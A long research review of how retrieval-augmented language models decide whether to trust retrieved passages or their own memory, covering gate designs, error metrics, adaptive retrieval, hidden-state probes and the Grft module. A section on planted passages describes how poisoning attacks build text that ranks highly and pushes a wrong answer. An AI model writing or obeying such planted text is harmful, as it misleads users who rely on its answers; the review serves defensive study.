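# How language models decide whether to use retrieved text, and how those gates fail

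## What a gate is, and the cases it has to tell apart

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads passages from an outside collection before it answers a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia, cut into about 21 million chunks of 100 words. They called the generator's trained weights its parametric memory and the index its non-parametric memory. Part of the appeal was that anyone can update the index by replacing an article, without the further training needed to change what the weights hold.

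Current systems follow the same outline with more steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence that begins before any question arrives, when the operator splits the documents into chunks and builds the index. When a question arrives, the system may rewrite it or decide not to search. If it searches, a retriever ranks the chunks by the words they share with the question, by how close their vector representations are to the question's, or by both. Later steps can reorder, trim or discard the results. The remaining passages usually go into the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. In "agentic" systems, the model chooses as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

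The model can draw on the retrieved text or on its memory, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone. Either can be wrong. Memory ends at the training date and contains errors from the training data, while a document collection can contain outdated pages, honest mistakes and planted text. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the combinations. If both sources are right, the model can use both. If only one is right, the model should follow that one, and if neither is, it should decline to answer.

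This goal is hard to dispute, but a running system doesn't have the correct answer, so it can't check which combination applies. It can only estimate whether the model has its own answer and how the passage relates to that answer.

### One question, four cases

*Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions in this second way, into four cases that also serve as training labels for its gate, Grft. One of its examples is the question "What is Sacramento the capital of?"

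In the first case, the model never learned the answer, and the retriever returns a sentence stating that Sacramento has been the capital of California since 1854. The model should rely on that sentence because it has no other source for the answer.

If a model that does know the answer receives the same sentence, its own knowledge and the sentence agree, so it makes no difference which one the model uses.

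Next, the model that can already answer correctly receives a passage that gives Sacramento as the capital of Harding County. This is a conflict, and Zeng and colleagues want the model to point out the contradiction and give both answers.

Finally, the same model receives a sentence about the Great Wall being in Beijing. The passage does not help, so the model should ignore it and answer "California" from memory.

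One combination is missing, where the model cannot answer correctly on its own and the passage does not help. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) include this case in *UniKnow* and want the model to abstain.

All of this depends on what "knowing" means. Kim and colleagues sample ten answers to a question without any passage, count the question as known if at least seven are correct and as unknown if none is, and leave out everything in between. That works for building a dataset, but a deployed system cannot apply the test because it needs the correct answer. The system can check only whether the model's answers are consistent, and a model can be consistently wrong. Memory also does not always hold a single answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict: within memory, where a model answers differently when the wording of a question changes; between passage and memory, as in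 the Harding County example; and among the retrieved passages.

Researchers mostly agree on what a model should do when the sources match or when one of them is empty, but they disagree about what it should do when the sources conflict. A legal example shows the difficulty better than the Sacramento one, where the reader already knows which side is right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, point to the 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, in which the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. If a model whose training ended in 2023 receives a passage about the ruling, the passage contradicts the model's memory and is right. A model with later training might instead receive a textbook page from 2015. The same two answers conflict, but this time the model's memory is right. In both cases, the model has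 a confident answer and a fluent passage that contradicts it.

Zeng and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who might prefer the passage when looking for updates and the model's memory when worried about misinformation. Kim and colleagues prefer the passage because they consider outside text generally newer and closer to the task. They also assume that the text they supply is accurate, which largely decides the question. Other researchers design their methods to protect correct memories from misinformation. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) criticizes existing methods for favoring one source or the other and lacking a way to adjust the balance.

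### What a gate computes

A gate is a rule or module that decides whether, or how strongly, retrieved text influences the answer. In its simplest form it is a number *g* between 0 and 1 that weights one source against the other:

*p*(answer) = *g* · *p*<sub>retrieved</sub>(answer) + (1 − *g*) · *p*<sub>memory</sub>(answer)

At *g* = 0 the system answers from memory alone, and at *g* = 1 from the retrieved text alone. The kNN-LM computes almost exactly this sum for each word. It looks up stored contexts that resemble the current one, predicts the next word from the words that followed them, and mixes that prediction with the language model's own. The original version used one fixed weight for every word. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the retrieved prediction more weight the more closely the best retrieved item matched the current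 context.

Suppose, for example, that memory gives California a probability of 0.9 and Harding County 0.1, while the retrieved passage gives Harding County 0.8 and California 0.2. With *g* = 0.5, California wins by 0.55 to 0.45. With *g* = 0.6, Harding County wins by 0.52 to 0.48. The answer flips at about *g* = 0.57, so a modest error in the weight can change it.

A soft gate can take any value from 0 to 1, while a hard gate allows only 0 or 1 and usually chooses by comparing a score with a threshold. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) uses a hard gate. The model drafts the first few words of an answer without any passages, the system computes how uncertain the draft is, and it retrieves only if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Dai and colleagues use soft weights that add up to 100% to divide the work of gathering evidence. If retrieval has a weight of 70%, seven of ten sub-questions go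 to the search system and three to the model's memory.

Most gates do not literally compute the sum above, and their values do not all mean the same thing. In Grft, a value of 1 means that the module should correct the model's processing, which is not the same as using the passage. *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scales the output of the feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the network's main store of factual knowledge. The scaling factor weakens memory when it is below 1 and strengthens it when it is above 1, so it can fall outside the range.

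### Where a gate can sit

A gate can act at four points in the pipeline, and its position fixes what evidence it has.

A gate that runs before retrieval can use only the question and the model's reaction to it. It can save the work of a search and keep bad passages away from questions the model can already answer. It cannot judge passages, because none have been retrieved yet. Tang and colleagues add that such a gate never gets feedback on its mistakes, because checking a decision requires running the option it did not choose.

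A gate that acts on the passages works as a filter between the retriever and the model. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) call this a query-time admission gate, which scores each retrieved document and then passes it, blocks it or sends it for review. Such a filter can compare the passages with one another and check where they came from. Many such filters never consult the model's memory.

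A gate inside the model reads hidden states, the vectors the network computes as it processes the question and passage together, and changes the computation while it runs. At this point, both the model's own knowledge and the passage are present. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't give if they offer their models only through an interface.

A gate that works on finished answers compares the answer the model wrote using the retrieved passages with the one it wrote without them. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same frozen model to produce both answers, then compares a score with a threshold to choose which one the user sees. The system has to generate two answers, and if both are wrong, the gate cannot return a correct one.

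Some systems use more than one of these positions. A search agent, for instance, may decide to retrieve text, then read the results and compare them with its own first answer.

### Four kinds of bad text

An unhelpful passage does not contain the answer. It may be unrelated to the question or close to its subject. Kim and colleagues build both kinds for the question of which film had "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" as its theme. The unrelated passage defines a Turkish monetary unit and is easy to dismiss. The related one is about other songs written for a film, and it is harder to dismiss because it shares much of the question's vocabulary.

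A misleading passage is relevant and fluent but supports a wrong answer, whatever the cause. The cause may be an ordinary mistake. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) cites a web page that gives a television season's release date as 30 May 2017, when the season had begun on 4 April and ended on 30 May.

A stale passage is genuine and was once correct, but it misleads because it is now out of date, like the textbook page on *Chevron*. Cattan and colleagues show the same effect with a question about how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage, for which the search results give 35, 37 and 38.

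A poisoned passage misleads because an attacker planted it to change the answer to a particular question.

The wording of a passage may not reveal which of these cases it is. A sentence naming Harding County could come from a careless author or an attacker, or, if the boundaries had once been different, it could be a true statement that is now out of date. The cases differ in the author's intent and the date, and the text may not give either. Researchers also define "bad" differently. Kumar and Sahaym study poisoned passages and exclude fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources, so a gate can do well by their definition and still accept every honest mistake.

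Passages can disagree even when none of them is bad. Sources on whether fasting helps people with diabetes conflict because the research does, and in such cases Cattan and colleagues want the model to summarize the debate neutrally. When the conflict comes from outdated information, they want the model to follow the newest source, and when it comes from misinformation, they want it to disregard the inaccurate source.

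### Measuring a gate's errors

A gate that judges passages can go wrong by accepting a bad one or by rejecting a good one. Suppose it sees 1,000 passages, 100 of them bad:

| | Gate rejects | Gate accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad passages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good passages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of bad passages the gate accepts, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of good passages it rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Neither rate depends on how common bad text is, but the gate's usefulness does. At the same rates, if only 10 of the 1,000 passages were bad, the gate would reject 8 bad passages and about 50 good ones.

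Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The operating point is the threshold someone actually uses, together with the error rates the gate produces there. Kumar and Sahaym give a standard rule for choosing it. Let *p* be the probability that a passage is bad. Accepting the passage has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from a miss, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false alarm. Rejecting is better once *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *ρ*), where *ρ* is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and just under 0.05 if a miss is twenty times as bad. The rule works only if the gate's probabilities are accurate.

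Many papers instead report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad passage as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, a detector can score well on it and still make a useless gate. If every bad passage scores 0.4 and every good one 0.1, the AUROC is 1, but a gate that rejects only passages scoring above 0.5 accepts all the bad ones.

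For planted text, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which *PoisonedRAG* (2024) defines as the fraction of targeted questions that the model answers as the attacker wants. This rate measures the whole system rather than the gate alone, since the model may resist a passage that the gate let through. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, object that it leaves out too much. They run each question with clean and poisoned passages, both with and without the defence, so that they can also count the answers that the defence itself spoils. They also object to the common practice of searching the answer for the attacker's words. A model that writes "one source names Harding County, but the answer is California" has resisted the attack, but a simple text search counts this as a success for the attacker. The same search would penalise any model that follows Zeng and colleagues'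 recommendation to give both answers in a conflict.

### Where researchers part

Much of the work on gates depends on which evidence researchers think deserves the most weight. Some would retrieve only when the model is uncertain. Others would retrieve regardless and train a small module to correct how the model uses the retrieved text. Those who consider the model's memory less reliable than retrieved text would normally favor the text. Others would compare the model's answers with and without retrieval. Still others would judge passages by their source and by their agreement with one another, because they do not trust the model's beliefs as a standard.

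The hardest case for all of these gates is a passage that conflicts with the model's memory. It is unclear whether any of their signals can distinguish a false passage from a correct update, or detect that a passage is out of date. Researchers trained many of the gates on a small number of constructed examples, often made by swapping one name for another, and errors in real documents are less regular. An attacker who knows how a gate works can also write text that passes it.

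## The view that a model should retrieve only when it does not know

The case for gating before retrieval is that a passage the system never fetches cannot mislead the model. If a model already knows what Sacramento is the capital of, a search can at best confirm the answer, and it might return a misleading page, such as the one about Harding County. Searching also takes time, and every retrieved passage makes the prompt longer.

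Retrieved passages can lower accuracy substantially. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Soft Prompting for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took questions that several models could answer from memory and added passages on the topic that lacked the answer. Accuracy fell by 25.1% to 49.1%, depending on the model. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on about 2,000 trivia questions. It answered 68.2% correctly from memory, but 61.6% when given the top five passages from a large Wikipedia index. The passages corrected the answers to 9.2% of the questions and spoiled the answers to 15.8%. A perfect gate, which would use the passages only when they helped, would have reached 77.4%.

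That result depends on how good the retrieved text is. Dong and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen3-8B five passages from a small pool that usually contained the answer, and its accuracy rose from 54.1% to 84.1%. The passages turned only 3.7% of answers from right to wrong, so a gate has little harm to prevent with a collection like this.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, write the decision as an inequality. The system should retrieve only if

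*P*<sub>ret</sub> · *P*<sub>gen</sub> > *P*<sub>param</sub>

where *P*<sub>ret</sub> is the chance that the retriever finds a correct passage, *P*<sub>gen</sub> the chance that the model then answers correctly, and *P*<sub>param</sub> the chance that it answers correctly from memory. If the first two are 0.7 and 0.9, the system should search whenever the model's own chance is below 0.63. The rule assumes that the model never answers correctly after reading a wrong passage, which is too pessimistic. A bigger problem is that most gates of this kind estimate only the right-hand side.

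### How a system estimates what the model knows

An early signal for when to retrieve was the popularity of the entity in the question. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reasoned that models store more facts about subjects that appear often in their training text. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. For each type of question, such as who directed a film, they used development data to choose a popularity threshold, and the system searched only when the entity fell below it. This method needs no access to the model's internals. But when people ask obscure questions about famous subjects, the system skips the search even though the model probably needs it.

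FLARE, also from 2023, uses the model's own token probabilities to decide when to search (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model first drafts its next sentence without searching. If every token's probability is above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it searches with a query based on the draft, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. Because this check repeats for each sentence, one answer can trigger several searches. A later method, DRAGIN, ignores words like "the", whose probability has little to do with whether the model knows a fact.

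Self-RAG fine-tunes a model to decide when to retrieve. The model produces "reflection tokens", special markers in its output that request a search or grade the retrieved passages. Unlike the other gates here, Self-RAG can also judge the results of a search, but it requires retraining the model.

Adaptive-RAG trains a smaller language model to classify each question and leaves the main model unchanged. The classifier chooses between no search, one search and repeated searches interleaved with reasoning. Chen and colleagues object that the classifier's measure of difficulty may not match what a particular model knows. A simply worded question can require a fact the model never learned.

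Other gates estimate the model's confidence from its hidden states, usually with a small classifier called a probe. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers and records the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model has written anything. The researcher labels each state by whether the model's answer was right, then fits the probe to predict the label. A gate can then trigger a search whenever the probe predicts a wrong answer.

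The method in *Decide Then Retrieve* needs no training. The model answers from memory, and the system averages the negative log-probability of the answer's *T* tokens:

*u* = −(1/*T*) · log *P*(answer | question)

It searches if *u* is above a threshold. Chen and colleagues tried strict thresholds. At *u* = 0.01, the average token has a probability of about 0.99, and at *u* = 0.001, about 0.999.

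Token probabilities are not always available. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) tested models from three families through a commercial-style interface in July 2026, and none returned usable probabilities. The gate had to use the numerical confidence each model gave when prompted, which is a different signal with its own problems.

### Plain scores against elaborate pipelines

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge*, compared eight published systems and 27 general-purpose uncertainty scores on six question sets, using the same model (Llama 3.1 8B) and the same retriever. The table gives some of their results on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. "Max entropy" is one of the uncertainty scores and measures how uncertain the next-token prediction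 is at the least certain point in the answer.

| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy | Model calls | Searches | 2WikiMultiHopQA: accuracy | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 31.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 37.4% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Max entropy | 50.6% | 1.7 | 0.73 | 37.6% | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6% | 2.0 | 0.98 | 45.4% | 5.2 | 2.64 |
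| FLARE | 45.0% | 3.1 | 2.07 | 42.4% | 3.9 | 2.85 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 4.5 | 2.24 | 45.6% | 5.8 | 2.92 |

On Natural Questions, the plain score does at least as well as the pipelines and uses less compute. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the two groups as comparable on multi-hop questions too, but the pipelines lead by five to eight points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. That lead probably comes from searching several times rather than from better gating, since IRCoT, which simply keeps searching until its reasoning reaches an answer, also scored 45.4%.

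None of the methods was good at detecting what the model knew. Averaging the entropy over the whole answer separated the model's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74 across the six sets. FLARE's signal scored between 0.51 and 0.62, and DRAGIN's between 0.46 and 0.58, which is close to guessing.

*Decide Then Retrieve* reports better accuracy than ordinary RAG, but with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, nearly all of the gain came from a component other than the gate, a second search that uses a passage written by the model as its query. The full system averaged 37.9% exact matches over five datasets, against 35.8% for ordinary RAG. At that setting it still searched on 92% of questions, and when Chen and colleagues removed the gate, accuracy was 37.8%. The gate helped the 72-billion-parameter model more, since that model can answer more questions without retrieval.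 On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it added about a point and a half. When asked whether it needed to search, the small model requested a search on only 0.1% of questions, and its accuracy fell to 22.9%.

Dong and colleagues object that researchers usually compare a gate with a system that always reads five or more passages, when reading one or two might do just as well. They set a cap on the average number of passages per question and compared the gate with the best policy that ignores the question, such as giving one passage to a random half of the questions. At a cap of half a passage, the gate beat this policy in all seven of their settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, because it gave the scarce passages to the questions that needed them most. At caps of one passage or more, it had a substantial advantage only on the Wikipedia index, where retrieval often did harm, and the largest gain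 was 5.1 points. For Qwen3-32B on the trivia questions, a perfect gate could add about nine points to the model's unaided accuracy, but the real one added about one.

The gate also saves less time than it appears to. The system must first have the model answer from memory to find out whether it is confident. In these tests, that took nearly as long as answering with one passage, so the gate saves time only if it skips the search for most questions.

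### Planted passages and the case of FLARE

The most striking evidence for this view comes from security research. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks written for plain RAG also work on more advanced designs. For the attacks meant to produce a specific wrong answer, they picked 100 questions and had a language model invent a wrong answer to each. The attacks added texts to a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. One part of a typical planted text repeats the question so that the retriever ranks it highly, and another part supports the wrong answer or tells the model to give it. The systems retrieved five passages per question and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

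The table shows the range over seven such attacks on Natural Questions.

| System | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 51–97% | 1–33% |
| AAR (adapted retriever) | 62–100% | 0–33% |
| SuRe (compares candidate answers) | 37–67% | 22–43% |
| Adaptive-RAG | 45–97% | 0–33% |
| IRCoT (repeated search) | 51–97% | 0–34% |
| RQ-RAG (splits up the question) | 57–73% | 14–28% |
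| FLARE | 4–12% | 64–68% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute FLARE's resistance to its skipping retrieval when it is unnecessary, and they call adaptive retrieval a promising direction for defence. Their explanation is plausible, because FLARE's accuracy hardly changed from one attack to the next, as one would expect if it were answering mostly from memory.

The second needs more care, because Adaptive-RAG also decides beforehand whether to retrieve, and it did about as badly as plain RAG. A gate helped only if it stayed closed on the questions under attack. How often it stays closed depends on the model and the threshold. In tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues with a different model, FLARE searched about twice per question on the same dataset. A version that searches that often would let in far more planted text. The attackers also chose their questions without regard to what the model knew.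 An attacker who knew about the gate could target questions that open it.

When the gate stays closed, the model also misses helpful text. Without any attack, plain RAG answered 82% of these questions correctly, compared with 64–68% for FLARE. In another version of the test, Zhang and colleagues added 30 correct passages per question to the collection. Under the same seven attacks, plain RAG then scored 74–97% and FLARE 75–78%, with plain RAG more accurate under six of the seven.

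### Confident errors

The argument so far assumes that a model has low confidence when it does not know the answer. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) shows how badly a gate can fail when this assumption is wrong. The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The gate accepts the answer if the confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise fetches more evidence, up to three times. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, Mistral Small 4 reported such high confidence that the gate made only seven searches per hundred questions. Accuracy was 42.1%, barely above the 39.1% the model reached from memory alone, while searching three times for every question raised it to 83.0%. The comparison favours searching, since Chhikara built the evidence from passages known to support the answer, mixed with distractors. Even so, the gate missed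 about half of the correct answers that searching made available.

One remedy is calibration, which replaces the model's stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence level that were right. If the model is right only half the time when it reports 0.75, the gate uses 0.50 instead and searches. This made Mistral's answers much more reliable, with 83.1% correct, but it now answered only 55.7% of the questions, so its overall accuracy rose only to 46.3%. On MuSiQue, a harder set, calibration cut overall accuracy from 15.9% to 3.3% because the gate almost never let the model answer. Chhikara explains that a calibrated score gives the chance that the current answer is right but does not estimate how much another search would help, which is the left-hand side of the inequality above.

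Token probabilities also do not reliably separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that the average token in Qwen3-1.7B's correct answers had a probability of about 0.90, against 0.86 in its incorrect ones, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. The most confident wrong answers were at about 0.95. A threshold high enough to catch those errors would also trigger retrieval for most of the questions the model answered correctly.

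Outdated knowledge is harder still for the gate to catch, because the model may have learned it well. The model whose training ended in 2023, before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, learned from text that treats *Chevron* as current law. It is therefore likely to state the old rule with high probability, and the gate will skip the search that could have corrected it. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 488 questions about matters after its training cutoff, nearly all of which named a year. Even with that hint, it declined to answer only 147 and got 246 wrong, though he had not verified many of the reference answers. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined in nearly every case where it would otherwise have failed. A question about agency deference that mentions no date gives neither model that hint. An operator could add a rule to always search on topics that change, but the decision would then no longer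 depend on what the model knows.

A gate that acts before retrieval also has no further effect once the text is retrieved. It triggers retrieval on the questions where the model's own answer is weakest, so the model has the least basis for rejecting a false passage. Choi and colleagues found the expected pattern in three such gates, which were good at preserving answers the model already had right but gained much less on the ones it had wrong. They attributed this to overconfidence. Averaged over several tasks, the gates scored slightly below ordinary RAG with one model and about one point above it with another.

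### Are the probes reading the model or the question?

Probes on hidden states seem to offer a way around overconfidence, since a model's hidden states might indicate that it does not know something even when its output does not. Researchers have reported probes that predict correctness with 80–90% accuracy. Kazei argues that such figures can mislead, because the hidden state also encodes the question, and the question alone may be enough to predict whether the model will be correct.

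Suppose a test set mixes easy questions about the past, which the model mostly gets right, with questions about events after the training cutoff, which it mostly gets wrong. A probe can then score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025, without detecting whether the model knows the answer. Kazei built a 784-question benchmark, ConfabQA, to separate a question's date from the model's knowledge of the answer. It includes obscure questions from before the cutoff, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, whose answers were probably in the training data but which the model often gets wrong. He also trained classifiers on features of the question alone, such as its words, length, subject and any year it named, and credited the probe only with the accuracy it added beyond the best classifier.

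For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe did better than the question features by 2.4 percentage points on the whole benchmark and 3.0 on the pre-cutoff questions, but 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. All these differences are within the noise. A gate built on this probe would do much the same thing as a popularity threshold or Adaptive-RAG's classifier while using more computation, and it would have no special way to detect a question that looks easy but that the model can't answer.

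The result does not hold for every model. On PopQA, the dataset that Mallen and colleagues built for their popularity thresholds, the probe added 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, it added 21.3 points for the Llama model and 9.6 for the Qwen model. Size does not explain the gap, since a Qwen model larger than the Llama one gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects that the difference comes from training. Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the published accounts of the Qwen models describe no such step. Kazei tested only models of up to four billion parameters. He also read the hidden state before the answer began, while other researchers have found more information about correctness in the tokens of the answer.

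## The view that a small trained module should correct the model's use of context

A system can retrieve text for every question and then correct how the model uses it, instead of using a gate to decide whether to retrieve. The model's hidden states then depend on both the question and the passage, so they may carry information about whether the passage agrees with what the model learned in training. A small module can use that information to adjust the model's processing. The model stays frozen, so training takes little compute and leaves its other abilities intact. This works only if hidden states differ between good and bad passages and a small change to them can alter the answer.

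### What hidden states reveal about a passage

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Knowledge Checking in Retrieval-augmented Generation*, looked for such differences a year before several of them published Grft. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. Their four checks were whether the model can answer the question without the passage, whether the passage helps on questions the model can answer, whether it helps on questions the model can't answer, and whether it contradicts the model's internal knowledge. For each check, they trained a classifier on the final layer's hidden state at the last input token, using roughly 100 examples of each kind.

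The simpler of the two classifiers tested takes the differences between the hidden states of paired examples, finds the two directions in which those differences vary most, and fits a logistic regression to each example's position in that plane. The other is a small neural network that learns to place examples of the same kind close together and examples of different kinds at least a set distance apart. It labels a new example by the example's average similarity to the positive training examples.

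The table compares the network's accuracy with that of two simpler methods: asking the model directly, and applying the best threshold to its output token probabilities.

| Check | Asking the model | Best probability score | Network on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know the answer? | 47% | 69% | 78% |
| Does the passage help, if the model does not know? | 55% | 62% | 81% |
| Does the passage help, if the model does know? | 56% | 60% | 85% |
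| Does the passage contradict the model's knowledge? | 50% | 50% | 95% |

Prompting the model to judge passages failed because it approved nearly all of them, good or bad. Using low token probabilities to detect contradictions gave an AUROC of 0.33 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. The model's confidence therefore tended to be higher after a false passage than after a true one, so a gate based on confidence would have tended to reject the good passages.

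The four results are not equally convincing. Kazei's objection to probes applies to the first check, because the unknown questions are about recent events and obscure subjects, while the known ones are questions most models can answer. A classifier could reach 78% partly by recognising the type of question. The contradiction check is safer because it pairs each question with both a true passage and a false one, so the question alone cannot reveal the label. The classifier might still respond to something in the passage itself, such as an implausible statement, without comparing the passage with what the model remembers. Mistral could answer all 1,146 questions in this test, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would behave differently with a model that lacked the knowledge.

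More recent work supports the basic finding. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) compares hidden states for conflicting and consistent versions of the same input, layer by layer. For most types of conflict, the AUROC for telling the two versions apart passes 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Conflicts that require world knowledge or several steps of reasoning to notice show up only in the deeper layers.

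In 2024, Zeng and colleagues also used their classifiers as a filter. Their system retrieved ten passages, discarded any that the classifiers marked as unhelpful or contradictory, and gave the model the two highest-ranked passages that remained. It checked for contradictions only on questions that the first classifier marked as known. To test the filter, they took 1,000 Natural Questions items that Mistral could answer, had ChatGPT write a misleading passage for each, and added those passages to the collection. Mistral's accuracy on these questions was 28.97% without the filter and 72.53% with it. Filters that worked by prompting the model barely helped, reaching about 30%.

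The noisy questions are designed to favour memory, and Mistral answered 97.21% of them correctly without retrieval. The filter recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to retrieval. It removed almost all of the misleading passages, so unhelpful passages that it missed probably explain much of the remaining loss. The results on the other Natural Questions items are more encouraging because their bad passages came from ordinary retrieval. Mistral scored 20.10% on these items from memory, 24.35% with unfiltered passages and 32.39% with filtered ones.

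The researchers say the method's main limit is that the model's hidden states may not be enough to judge whether a passage is correct when the model doesn't know the answer. They expect that this would take outside sources.

### How Grft edits the hidden state

A filter can only keep a passage or drop it. Grft leaves the passage in the prompt and changes the model's processing of it. At one chosen layer, it replaces the hidden state *h* with

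*h*′ = *h* + *g* · Δ(*h*)

where *g* is the gate and Δ(*h*) is the edit. The gate is

*g* = σ(**W**<sub>g</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>g</sub>)

**W**<sub>g</sub> holds one learned weight for each number in *h*, *b*<sub>g</sub> is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is a logistic regression on the hidden state, much like a simple probe.

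The edit is

Δ(*h*) = **R**<sup>T</sup>(**W***h* + **b** − **R***h*)

Zeng and colleagues took this formula from *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, which trains small changes to a model's hidden states instead of changing its weights. In Grft, **R** and **W** have four rows each. **R***h* gives the coordinates of *h* along four learned directions, and **W***h* + **b** gives their replacement values. The module subtracts the old coordinates from the new ones, and **R**<sup>T</sup> turns the difference back into a vector with the same number of dimensions as *h*.

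As *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) sets out, the directions in this form of ReFT have unit length and lie at right angles to one another. If the same holds in Grft, the gate has a simple effect on the four coordinates:

new coordinates = (1 − *g*) · **R***h* + *g* · (**W***h* + **b**)

Everything in *h* outside those four directions stays the same. Suppose one coordinate is 2 and the module's replacement value is −1. With a gate of 0.9 the coordinate becomes −0.7, and with a gate of 0.1 it becomes 1.7. Subtracting **R***h* makes this a replacement. A variant of ReFT called DiReFT omits that term, so it adds the new values to the old ones.

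A high gate value therefore means "intervene", not "accept the passage". The gate should be near 0 for the passage that correctly names California, and near 1 for both the Harding County passage and the sentence about the Great Wall. The last two need different responses, and a single gate value can't specify which, so the difference has to come from the edit, whose replacement values depend on *h*.

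The module has 36,869 parameters, about 0.0005% of the 6.74 billion in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the Meta model used in the main experiments. (The paper's abstract gives 0.0004%.) Each of the model's hidden states has 4,096 numbers, so the gate has 4,097 parameters, one weight for each number plus the constant. The edit has 32,772 parameters, with 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 each in **R** and **W** and four in **b**. LoRA, a common method of lightweight fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices, used 2.1 million parameters in the same experiments.

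### What the module learns from

Each training example combines a question, a passage, the output the model should write and a label for the gate.

| Question | Passage | Output the model should write | Gate label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Correct | The passage's answer | 0 |
| Known | Correct | The answer | 0 |
| Known | Contradictory | A note that the passage contradicts the model's knowledge, then both answers | 1 |
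| Known | Unhelpful | A note that the passage does not help, then the model's own answer | 1 |

The questions come from ConflictQA, a dataset that adds true and false passages to the questions in PopQA. ChatGPT wrote the false passages. For unhelpful passages, Zeng and colleagues used either one from a different question or the highest-ranked Wikipedia text that did not contain the answer.

To find out what the model knows, they asked each question three times without a passage. They counted a question as known if all three answers were correct and as unknown if all three were wrong, and left out the rest. That gave 1,391 known and 5,587 unknown questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly would get all three right only about half the time, so the known questions are mostly ones the model can reliably answer from memory.

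However, "unknown" covers both questions for which the model has no answer and questions on which it reliably gives the same wrong answer. The gate label is 0 when a correct passage contradicts one of these wrong answers, but 1 when a false passage contradicts a correct answer. To get both cases right, the gate would need some sign of which side is true, beyond the fact that they disagree. The experiments do not separate confident errors from ignorance, so they can't show whether Grft detects such a sign.

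The training set is very small, but the abstract's figure of "fewer than 200 examples" does not match the details. The main experiments used 100 known and 100 unknown questions, exactly 200, while the appendix lists 400 samples. These two figures would be consistent if each known question appeared three times, with a correct, a contradictory and an unhelpful passage, and each unknown question appeared once. That would also give equal numbers of examples with gate labels 0 and 1. Only the smaller training sets in a side experiment had fewer than 200 examples.

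Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the usual one for fine-tuning and penalises the model for giving low probability to the words of the desired output. The second trains the gate to match its label *z*:

*L*<sub>gate</sub> = −[*z* log *g* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *g*)]

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would train the gate to do the opposite of its labels. For an example with label 1, the loss would be −0.11 at a gate value of 0.9 and −2.30 at 0.1, so minimising it would push the gate towards 0. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the trained gates behave as intended, but anyone who reimplements Grft from the printed formula would need to add the minus sign.

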